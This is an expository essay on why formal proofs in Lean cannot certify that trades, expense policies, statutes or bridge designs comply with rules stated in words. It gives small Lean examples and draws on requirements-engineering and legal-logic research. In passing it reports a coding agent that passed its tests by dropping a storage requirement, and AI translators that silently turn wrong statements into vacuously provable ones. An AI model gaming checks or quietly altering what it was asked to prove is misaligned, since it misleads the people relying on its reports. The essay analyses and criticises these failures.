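# Limits of formal verification for legal compliance, accounting rules and bridge safety

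## What a proof assistant checks, and the proposal to answer only with a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, usually a computer program or a circuit, has a precisely stated property. Much of this work is done in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which are programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a form that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians use them to determine whether long arguments are correct, and engineers use them to verify compression software, cryptographic code and the rules that govern access to cloud services. A newer idea is to apply the same method to claims that people normally state in words and argue about, for example that a payment is lawful, that a company's accounts give a fair picture, or that a bridge is safe.

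Interest in the idea comes from the fact that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, produce fluent answers that are sometimes false. Dhyey Mavani, who works on generative AI at LinkedIn, argued for a remedy in a VentureBeat article in November 2025. He starts from Aristotle, a mathematics system by the startup Harmonic that shows the user an answer only after Lean has accepted a proof of it, and extends this approach to other fields. A finance assistant would answer only if it could produce a formal proof that the answer "adheres to accounting rules or legal constraints". An AI system that designs bridges, an example Mavani takes from an online forum, would have to prove that its design respects load tolerances, material strength and design codes. Compliance would be stated as a theorem in Lean, and Mavani writes that the theorem, once proved, "serves as an unimpeachable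 safety certificate".

Such a system, called a proof-gated assistant, releases an answer or an action only if a formal checker accepts a proof that stated constraints hold. If it finds no proof, it abstains. Mavani acknowledges that Lean needs a precise specification, that one is hard to get from messy situations, and that autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into Lean by AI, needs more progress. But the article groups these difficulties under "scalability" and treats them as labor that better tools will reduce. A very small example can help show whether labor is really the problem.

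### A trade limit in Lean

Suppose an investment firm has the rule that no single trade may exceed 10% of available capital. The firm has 2,000,000 dollars, and its assistant proposes a trade of 150,000. In Lean the matter might look like this:

```
def availableCapital : Nat := 2000000
def trade : Nat := 150000

def WithinLimit (t c : Nat) : Prop := 10 * t ≤ c

theorem trade_allowed : WithinLimit trade availableCapital := by
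  unfold WithinLimit trade availableCapital
  decide
```

The lines that begin with `def` are definitions, which name things. Two name whole numbers (`Nat` is Lean's word for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on). `WithinLimit` names the condition, for any trade `t` and capital `c`, that ten times the trade is no more than the capital, which is the 10% rule without fractions. This condition is the formal specification, the statement meant to capture the rule.

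The `theorem` line contains the claim, and the proof follows `by`. The command `unfold` replaces the names with their definitions, which leaves 10 × 150,000 ≤ 2,000,000. The command `decide` then checks that 1,500,000 is at most 2,000,000. The last line would fail for a trade of 250,000 because no proof exists, and the assistant would have to abstain or suggest a smaller trade.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, which are abstract principles of logic with no bearing on capital or trades. Users can also add their own. Someone who added the axiom that every trade is within the limit could then "prove" that any trade is allowed, so careful checkers always print the list of axioms a theorem depends on.

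The kernel is the small core program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. In Lorica's podcast interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that to trust a result proved in Lean, one needs to trust only the kernel. Bugs in the editor or guesses by the language model that wrote the proof don't matter, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. This is a large part of the appeal of Mavani's proposal, in which an untrustworthy component searches for a proof and a small, trustworthy one checks it.

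In 2026 AI systems turned out to be very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and Lean's developers published two postmortems on kernel flaws in August alone. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that a user can check the same proof with several independently written programs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has its own machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that a standard form of set theory is. Its creator, Breitner, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless explicitly asked to. Compilers and hardware still pose some risk, but several different programs would now have to accept a false theorem for it to go undetected.

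The kernel deserves its reputation, but all it established about the trade is that 1,500,000 is no more than 2,000,000. Someone typed in the figure of 2,000,000 as a definition, so it does not appear in the list of axioms that careful checkers print. If the firm has pledged 800,000 of the money as collateral for a loan, the capital available is arguably 1,200,000, the limit is 120,000, and the trade breaks the rule, yet the proof remains valid. Whether the trade complies depends on what "available" means, and that word occurs only inside a name. If `availableCapital` were renamed `x` throughout, Lean would accept the file exactly as before.

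A more candid theorem would carry its assumption in its own statement. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture slides, gives a real case. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level. The theorem contains the condition that the data be smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, so anyone who reads it can see where the guarantee stops. The trade limit can have the same treatment:

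```
theorem allowed_if (c : Nat) (h : 1500000 ≤ c) : WithinLimit 150000 c := by
  unfold WithinLimit
  omega
```

This means that for any capital `c` of at least 1,500,000, a trade of 150,000 is within the limit. (The command `omega` handles simple arithmetic of this kind.) This is a better certificate, meaning a proof with its definitions and assumptions that others can recheck. A compliance officer can see from it that they need to find out whether the firm really has 1,500,000 available, which has to be checked outside Lean.

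### From the specification to the world

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, examines what it means to say that a computer system does what its buyers want. Zave sums up its message by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". People want a program for what it makes true in the world around it, not for its internal properties.

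The scheme has three parts. A requirement (R) is what people want to be true in the world. A specification (S) describes how the system is to behave where it touches the world, through its sensors, buttons, messages or orders. Domain assumptions (D) are statements about how the world is anyway, whatever the system does. The system is adequate if the domain assumptions and the specification together entail the requirement, which logicians write as

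D, S ⊢ R.

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), illustrates this with a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never show green at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. Proving that the light meets the specification does not prove the requirement, because a driver can run a red light. If we assume that drivers obey the law and that cars work, the requirement follows, though only "in a hand-wavy way", in the lecturers' words. Even then it depends on the hardware and the power supply. Their other example is a coin-operated turnstile at a park entrance. If the barrier is proved to unlock only after payment, concluding that nobody enters free still requires assuming that the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under.

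Here is the trade limit in the same terms. Let *t* be the size of the trade that the assistant checks and *c* the capital figure in the firm's database. Let *T* be the amount the broker actually trades and *C* the capital the firm really has available at that moment. The requirement concerns only the last two: 10*T* ≤ *C*. The specification concerns only the first two: the assistant sends an order only if 10*t* ≤ *c*. To connect them one needs two domain assumptions, that the database does not overstate the capital (*c* ≤ *C*) and that the broker trades no more than the order (*T* ≤ *t*). Then

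10*T* ≤ 10*t* ≤ *c* ≤ *C*,

and the requirement follows. Lean would accept this argument at once. It would accept *c* ≤ *C* and *T* ≤ *t* as hypotheses too, and no proof in Lean could show that either is true of a given firm on a given Tuesday.

The inequality 10*T* ≤ *C* is a formula, while the firm's rule is a sentence, so something still has to connect the two. Zave and Jackson call this connection a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. "*C* is the cash in the firm's accounts at the time of execution, less collateral and unsettled purchases" would be a designation. It has to be informal because its purpose is to tie symbols to things that are not symbols.

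Between the firm's rule and a trade that respects it there are therefore four links, and each can fail separately.

The formal specification may not mean what the rule means. Suppose the rule limits a single trade to at most 10% of the firm's capital, which is 2,000,000. If the assistant sends two orders of 150,000 for the same share, each passes, although the firm now has 15% of its capital in one position. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what "a single trade" means. The specification can also contain a mistake that is easy to miss. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so if "at most 10%" is written as `t * 100 / c ≤ 10`, a trade of 219,999 passes, although it is almost 11% of capital.

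The formula may be correct but the input data may not match the world. A firm's capital figure may date from last night, or include money that the firm has pledged elsewhere. For a bridge, the data that may be wrong include the expected traffic, the wind, the soil and the strength of the steel.

A proof assistant checks whether a proof derives its conclusion from the definitions and assumptions. An attempt to prove a conclusion can fail because the conclusion doesn't follow, or because it does follow but nobody finds the proof.

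After a proof assistant accepts a proof, other people and machines still affect what happens. A broker's system may execute an order twice. A contractor may depart from the verified design, and a bridge that met every condition on opening day may later rust.

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. When the search for a proof fails, the assistant abstains, and the user knows it. When the formula or the data are wrong, the proof usually still goes through, and the user receives an answer with a certificate. This is a false acceptance, in which the checker passes something that breaks the requirement. The simplest cause is a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. That result passed a set of tests, not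 a proof, but a proof of the same incomplete list of properties would also have let it through.

### Finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle

For most of the field's history, the third of these links took the most work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the retrospective on seL4, an operating-system core that its developers proved correct by hand. The team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of program. Almost nobody verified anything because it took so much work, and a critic of Mavani's proposal could have objected on that ground alone.

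That objection no longer holds, because AI systems can now write formal proofs far harder than a calculation such as 10 × 150,000. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and that independently written kernels accepted the proof. Earlier that fall, AI agents had written out a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The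 man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

To certify the Riemann proof, the communities applied four tests. The first on their list was whether the *statement* is correct, which doesn't depend on the proof. They could quickly answer yes because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Some theorems lack a vetted statement. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, reports that nobody is known to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The firm's rule on "available capital" also lacks a vetted library entry.

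Programs are closer than pure mathematics to what a finance assistant would have to handle, but Mavani's figures for them are out of date. The article says that a leading model could fully verify only about 12% of the tasks in VeriBench, a set of programming problems in Lean, and that an agent which corrected itself with Lean's feedback reached nearly 60%. But according to the abstract of *VeriBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 12.5% of the programs to *compile*, which is a weaker achievement than verifying them.

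By late 2026, AI models could prove many benchmark programs correct. VeriContest is a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems with expert-reviewed specifications. In May 2026, the best model tested on it, GPT-5.5, could prove a given program correct on the first attempt in 13.95% of cases. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems produced by translating the programs and specifications into Lean, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The two results are not directly comparable, since the later run used a different proof language and allowed up to forty official checks per theorem, but 71% of the proofs passed the first check. Opus 5.5 was also tested in the benchmark's original proof language on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it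 failed on one.

These are short programs with clear descriptions, and someone had already written the specifications. Results are more mixed when the AI system must also decide what to prove. In the May tests on VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from the English description 48.31% of the time, compared with 92.18% for writing the program. A theorem can also be true and proved but irrelevant. A later version of *VeriBench* lets agents choose their own theorems about a program, then measures how much of the reference theorems' content they cover. None of three agents scored above 0.11, on a scale where 1 is full coverage.

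People are not reliably better at this. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents work through CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. On the entries whose premises were sound, the best agents got from the description to a proved program up to 96.2% of the time. The agents also objected to many of the references, giving arguments or counterexamples. The audit found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

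## Whether a formal statement says what the rule says

People who ask whether a legal or accounting rule can be stated in Lean may be asking whether anyone can write the rule in Lean at all, whether a particular formula means the same thing as the rule, whether the rule has one definite meaning, or whether anyone can prove or refute the formula. A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others.

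Writing a rule down is almost always possible, because Lean lets users leave terms undefined. Suppose a company reimburses reasonable expenses:

```
theorem reimburse (Expense : Type) (IsReasonable Reimbursable : Expense → Prop)
    (policy : ∀ e, IsReasonable e → Reimbursable e)
    (dinner : Expense) (h : IsReasonable dinner) : Reimbursable dinner :=
  policy dinner h
```

Here `∀ e` means "for every e", and the arrow in the policy line means "if … then". The theorem assumes the policy and that a particular dinner was reasonable, and concludes that the company reimburses it. Lean accepts the one-line proof. Nothing in the file specifies what makes an expense reasonable, so the theorem holds whether the dinner cost 40 dollars or 4,000.

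The other three problems all appear in CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming tasks in which about half of the reference specifications were arguably wrong. The faulty references compile, so writing them was possible, but they don't mean what the descriptions mean. In 13 further entries, Sosso and colleagues found the reference sound, but the English description allowed another equally defensible reading. Two more entries depended on open conjectures in number theory, so the agents could not finish the proof however clear the task was.

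### Why faithfulness has to be judged

It would be convenient if the proof assistant could also settle whether a formula is faithful to its source. A short argument shows that it can't:

1. A proof in a proof assistant derives a formal statement from other formal statements.
2. A rule written in English is not a formal statement.
3. So the rule itself cannot occur in a proof, either as an assumption or as the conclusion. Only a formula that stands in for it can.
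4. A proof that the specification is equivalent to this stand-in shows that two formulas agree. Whether the stand-in means what the rule means is the original question again.
5. So at some point a person or an AI system has to judge, without a proof, that a formula matches the text.

The premise that the rule is not formal is the easiest to dispute, because a legislature could enact a rule directly as code, leaving nothing to translate. But few rules that a bank or a benefits office has to follow exist in that form, and the drafters would still have to judge whether the code does what they want.

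In his 1970 paper "English as a Formal Language", the logician Richard Montague argued that one can treat English with the same mathematical tools as logic. If a formal theory assigned a formula to every English sentence, one could prove that a specification is the formula assigned to a particular rule. Such a proof would be useful if people had tested the theory on thousands of other sentences. But somebody would still have to judge whether the theory assigns the right meanings, including the right meaning for "available" in a rule about capital.

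These points date back at least to the 1970s, when DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Their paper begins with the logician J. Barkley Rosser asking someone who offers a precise definition of a vague intuition, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" People who build verification tools accept the point. According to Lean's reference manual, a check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) write, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence", but they propose a way to judge more reliably whether it does.

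There are still objective grounds for judging whether a formula is faithful to a rule. People can see without a proof that `10 * t ≤ c` means "t is at most a tenth of c". Proofs can also show that a formula is unfaithful, once people agree about a single case. If everyone accepts that a 4,000-dollar dinner is unreasonable and the formula allows it, the formula is wrong. Judging one dinner is much easier than judging a formula about all dinners, and most methods of checking specifications try to take advantage of this.

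### Mistranslation in mathematics

Mistakes in translating statements into formal language are common even in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions and nobody gains from reading them loosely. Kevin Buzzard's guide on the Xena blog contains a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

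That mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem. It's worse when a mistake makes something provable that ought to be false. Suppose a lender may approve a loan only if the monthly payment is at most 40% of the borrower's monthly income:

```
def Affordable (payment income : Nat) : Prop :=
  payment * 100 / income ≤ 40

example : Affordable 900 0 := by
  unfold Affordable
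  decide
```

Lean accepts this as a proof that a payment of 900 is affordable on an income of 0, because division by zero in Lean gives 0 by convention, and 0 is at most 40. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the same problem with a Lean function called `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. If a textbook defines *n* as the smallest number with some property, and no number has it, the definition is defective, but the Lean version sets *n* to 0 and everything after it compiles. An AI system that keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it can easily end up with a version like this.

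A set of assumptions can also go wrong as a whole. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true but worthless, and logicians call its proof vacuous. Say that one section of a rulebook sets a deadline of 30 days, another sets 45, and a translator writes down both:

```
theorem lawful (deadline : Nat) (h1 : deadline = 30) (h2 : deadline = 45)
    (PaymentIsLawful : Prop) : PaymentIsLawful := by
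  omega
```

The proof uses no fact about the payment, and `PaymentIsLawful` could stand for any claim. Each assumption faithfully translates its own section, but the two contradict each other. A machine can often detect such a contradiction. An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together, would immediately find the one between these two assumptions.

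AI translators produce vacuous theorems in practice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a case from the benchmark FaithformBench, which gave the translator Kimina a deliberately wrong step: 3ˣ = 5, therefore 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Kimina's Lean version made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the wrong step becomes provable. In the benchmark's tests, every specially trained translator made silent corrections of this kind, and the problem was worst in the translators that did best on correct statements.

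### What "checked in Lean" covers

Buzzard's guide lists four questions to ask about a claim that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Compiling a proof can be a practical problem. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. A tool called Comparator, documented on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, checks whether the code proves the theorem as stated. It takes one file with the trusted statement and another with the proof, checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both, allows only listed axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Running several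 independent kernels guards against kernel bugs.

Machines can do all of that, but a person has to check that the formal statement matches the text, which sometimes takes a lot of patience. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

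A successful proof can reassure mathematicians that their definitions are right, but it gives compliance officers little such reassurance. Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's unchecked definitions of the finite simple groups is that Axiom's system proved the classification theorem. This makes sense, because the theorem gives a complete list of groups, and a wrong entry would probably have made it false. But many wrong readings of a trading rule would still make "This trade is within the limit" true, so a proof of that statement is hardly any evidence that the reading was right.

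### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

In a paper with accompanying Lean code, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean code does not verify the paper's argument. They do not dispute the theorem, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that it is correct.

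They compare two passages of the paper with the Lean code. The first is a lemma that bounds a solution's derivatives up to order *m* using the input's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The nearest theorem in the Lean code needs order *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The second is a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument. The paper's versions may well be right, but the Lean code does not prove them.

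The same article shows why with a toy example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the argument in the prompt was still wrong.

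A proof-gated assistant would have the same problem if it gave users an English explanation along with a Lean certificate. The certificate would support the conclusion as formalized, but the explanation could cite the wrong provision, or misstate the right one, without affecting the proof. Anyone who wants to contest a decision will probably read the explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer can translate faithfully in every case. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every number, then neither *n* nor *r* exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

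The translator therefore has to find out whether *n* exists. If the equations may have nine or more unknowns, no program can do this correctly for all of them. This would be true even if the program could use a device that solved the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" raise the difficulty without limit.

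The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the translator must be right about every text in an infinite family built for the purpose and may never answer "I don't know". It does not apply to a translator that sometimes abstains, and the article accepts that a trustworthy translator would have to abstain sometimes. The article also treats a passage as untranslatable when *n* does not exist. This is arguably too strict, since a careful translator could write "if there is such an *n*" into its formal statement, just as the second version of the trade theorem included its assumption about capital. The result rules out a perfect universal translator, but it gives no estimate of how often an ordinary one would misread an expenses policy, where the difficulty comes from words such as "reasonable" rather than from equations in nine unknowns.

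### Ways to check a specification

The simplest check is for a person to read the formula next to the rule. This works well for short formulas and readers who know both languages. People wrote the references in CLEVER, and their mistakes show how this check can fail. Sosso and colleagues trace 48 of the 80 faulty references to pitfalls of writing in Lean. In 15 problems the reference had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P then Q", and in 12 problems Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the writer intended. The rest were errors of meaning, most often a misreading of the English, which occurred in 21 references. An accountant who reviews a Lean file is unlikely to notice a missing bracket, and a Lean expert may not know what an accounting standard requires.

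Trying the formula on cases with known answers requires less expertise. An income of zero would have exposed the error in the loan formula immediately, if anyone had thought to try it. Computers can generate thousands of cases, but this also misses many errors. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs flagged 18 of the 161 entries as defective, against 80 in the later audit. Writing a program and trying to prove it correct does not reliably reveal faults either. In the audit, this revealed only about half of the flawed references. For most of the others, the AI agents proved a program correct against the wrong specification, which happened more often when the fault had made the specification too weak.

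For people who can't read Lean, an AI system could translate the formula back into English so that they can compare it with the original rule. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone then has to check this translation too. Names are a particular danger because Lean ignores them, but a language model's translation can be influenced by them. The model may well translate `availableCapital` as "the firm's available capital" even if the definition is only a number that somebody typed in, and the translation would then seem to match the rule perfectly. Having the system spell out every definition in full would help.

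Relying on other AI systems to compare formal statements with their sources has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. AI did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction in the Lean community. According to Meta's paper, 56% of the statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy looked at that book and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

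Another approach is to compare several independent translations. A machine can sometimes prove that two formulas are equivalent, but agreement is only informative if the translators tend to make different mistakes. In the CLEVER audit, agents occasionally proved their own specification equivalent to a faulty reference. Either both had the same bug, both relied on the same faulty definition, or both were impossible to satisfy. (Two impossible specifications are trivially equivalent, because each rules out every program.) Disagreement is ambiguous too, since it may mean an error or a second legitimate reading. When the researchers had Claude write down all the admissible readings for 105 of the entries, it produced 290 specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

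### Comparing formulas by strength

Acar and Goldweber, who work on this problem at Amazon Web Services, start from the fact that an inexact translation is often good enough if its errors fall on the safe side. A formula is *sufficient* if the rule allows everything the formula allows. It is *necessary* if it allows everything the rule allows. Someone who enforces a security rule wants a sufficient formula, which may block some permitted configurations but lets no violation through.

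One of their examples is a rule that all methods in an API Gateway stage must have logging enabled. (A stage is a published version of a web service, and its methods are the kinds of request that it accepts.) Let *M* mean that the stage has at least one method, and *L* that every method it has is logged. A language model wrote ten formulas for the rule. Four were equivalent to *M* → *L*, "if there are methods, they are all logged", and three to *M* ∧ *L*, "there are methods, and they are all logged". The difference between the lenient formula and the strict one is

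(*M* → *L*) ∧ ¬(*M* ∧ *L*) ⟺ ¬*M*,

that is, a stage with no methods. This is the same choice between "and" and "if" that CLEVER's writers often got wrong, except that here "and" is right, because on Amazon's platform a stage without logging counts as a violation. A majority vote among the ten formulas would have picked the lenient one.

The language model writes a pool of candidate formulas, and a solver determines which of them imply which others, arranging them in a graph from strict to lenient. The search starts with the strictest formulas. At each step toward a more lenient one, the solver computes exactly which additional cases it would allow, and the system repeatedly asks the language model whether those cases still satisfy the English rule. If most of the answers are yes, the search moves to the more lenient formula. Otherwise it keeps the stricter one. A second search starts from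 the lenient end and finds the strictest formulas that the rule guarantees. Any gap between the two results is itself a formula, such as ¬*M*, which a person can resolve by answering a question, in this case whether a stage with no methods is compliant.

Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the first search always ends in a sufficient formula, provided that the language model never wrongly approves a step. The method therefore still depends on judgment, as the argument about faithfulness implies it must, but it breaks one large judgment about a formula and a sentence into small ones about specific differences. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the result is only stricter than necessary.

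They tested the method on 64 security properties of Amazon's services. For 44 of these, all the candidate formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared each method's choice with how the services actually behaved:

| How the formula was chosen | Matches the expert's | Safe but too strict | Lets a violation through | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
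| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same questions to the model, but one per formula and no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same language model and changes only the question put to it. The model was much better at assessing a small, explicit difference than a whole formula.

A larger test, on 152 statements, gave worse results. A language model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspect, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 13 were too weak. In three cases the model had approved a step it should have refused. In the other ten no candidate was sufficient, and the paper counts these as abstentions, giving a safety rate of "at least" 98%. But in those ten cases the program returned a formula instead of abstaining, because it assumed without checking that its strictest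 candidates were sufficient. Nobody inspected the formulas that the model had not flagged, so 98% is an upper limit even if the ten are counted as safe.

The small study also allowed a direct test of the language model's judgments. The solver could decide 23 of the 30 steps that the model had approved, and 22 of those steps were right. This test had to treat the expert's formula as the true meaning of the rule. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also written the candidates and flagged the suspect results, so a misreading at the start could have gone unnoticed throughout.

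For many legal rules, it is not safe to err on the side of strictness. A security team can tolerate a formula that blocks a few harmless configurations, but a benefits office that applies a formula stricter than the statute refuses people who are entitled to payment, which is unlawful too. The office needs a formula that is both sufficient and necessary. The method produces one only when its two searches meet, which happened in 13 of the 20 cases.

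## Statutes that work as calculations

Some statutes are easier to formalize because they already describe a calculation. Citizenship by birth depends on dates, places and parents, a family benefit depends on income and the number of children, and an election result depends on the marks on ballots. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) call such laws "algorithms in disguise". If a formal proof can ever establish that a decision is lawful, it should be able to do so for decisions under these statutes.

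### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983 a student named Fariba Sadri, working with logic programmers at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. Sadri had no expert legal help. The translation covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and the complete set came to about 500 rules, as Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) report in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. The rules were written for Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of statements of the form "A if B and C". Under the Act's opening provision, for example, a person becomes a British citizen at birth if

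- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
- the birth took place on or after the day the Act came into force, and
- at that time the father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts, such as where Peter was born and who his father is. It can then list the rules and facts it used to reach its answer.

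Vague language caused less trouble than the team had expected, because it mattered only at the lowest level of detail. Most of the Act defines its concepts in terms of simpler ones, down to facts like a date of birth. Where a definition ends in a vague phrase like "good character" instead, the program can give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The team also found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, and usually had little difficulty identifying the intended meaning.

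They had more trouble with how the parts of the Act depend on each other. Their first rules could be used to show only that a person was a citizen. But a later subsection applies to people who are not citizens under the two subsections before it, so the program also had to record the provision under which each person had acquired citizenship, and when. A much later section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which can change who counts as the child's father. "X is a parent of Y" therefore had to become "X is a parent of Y on date Z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change too.

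The Act also left gaps that the team had to fill. It gives citizenship to newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom, but does not specify when they acquire it. The program uses the day the baby was found. Sergot and colleagues admit that the date of birth would fit the text better, but nobody can be expected to know it exactly.

They compare their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory and write that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". They met this limit with a statute they had chosen because it was unusually easy.

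The provision on abandoned babies caused a different kind of problem. Such a baby counts as having been born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it would treat both as unqualified and refuse citizenship to the babies the provision is meant to protect. The program has to distinguish evidence that the parents don't qualify from a lack of evidence that they do.

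Even with that distinction, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen may have to be withdrawn. It depended on the absence of information about the parents, and the police may later identify them and find that neither was a citizen or settled in the country. Sergot and colleagues note that the Act makes no provision for this, and that the drafters do not seem to have thought of it.

### Exceptions and default logic

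In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and mathematics depends on it, because proving a new theorem must not invalidate an old one. Legal rules lack this property because a statute usually states a general rule and then, sometimes many pages later, exceptions that can remove a conclusion drawn from the rule. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from American tax law: interest payments are deductible, unless they are personal, unless they are mortgage payments.

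A translator who writes these provisions as three ordinary "if … then" statements gets a contradiction. Interest on a personal loan is deductible because it is interest, and not deductible because it is personal. Any conclusion would then follow, as with the two deadlines of 30 and 45 days. The contradiction disappears if the translator writes every exception into the general rule: interest is deductible if it is not personal, or if it is personal but paid on a mortgage. This is correct and works well for three short provisions, but the formula no longer looks like the statute, so it is harder for a lawyer to check. The translator also has to rewrite it whenever the legislature adds an exception.

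In *A Logic for Statutes* (2017), the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky recommends a different logic, called default logic. She argues that reasoning from statutes is often *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusions, even after everyone has agreed on what the words mean. Default logic represents this directly, using a set of facts, a set of default rules, and an order of priority among the rules. The reasoner starts with the facts and goes through the rules that apply, from highest priority to lowest. If a rule's conclusion is consistent with everything accepted so far, the reasoner accepts it, and otherwise skips the rule.

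For interest payments, the mortgage rule has the highest priority, followed by the rule on personal interest and then the general rule. If a payment is personal interest on a mortgage, the mortgage rule makes it deductible, and the reasoner skips the rule on personal interest because it would contradict this result. If the loan is not a mortgage, the rule on personal interest makes the payment non-deductible, and the reasoner skips the general rule.

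Someone also has to supply the order of priority as an input. The text often makes this order obvious with phrases such as "subject to subsection (2)". When it doesn't, the translator has to decide which provision prevails, which is a legal question.

### A family benefit in Catala

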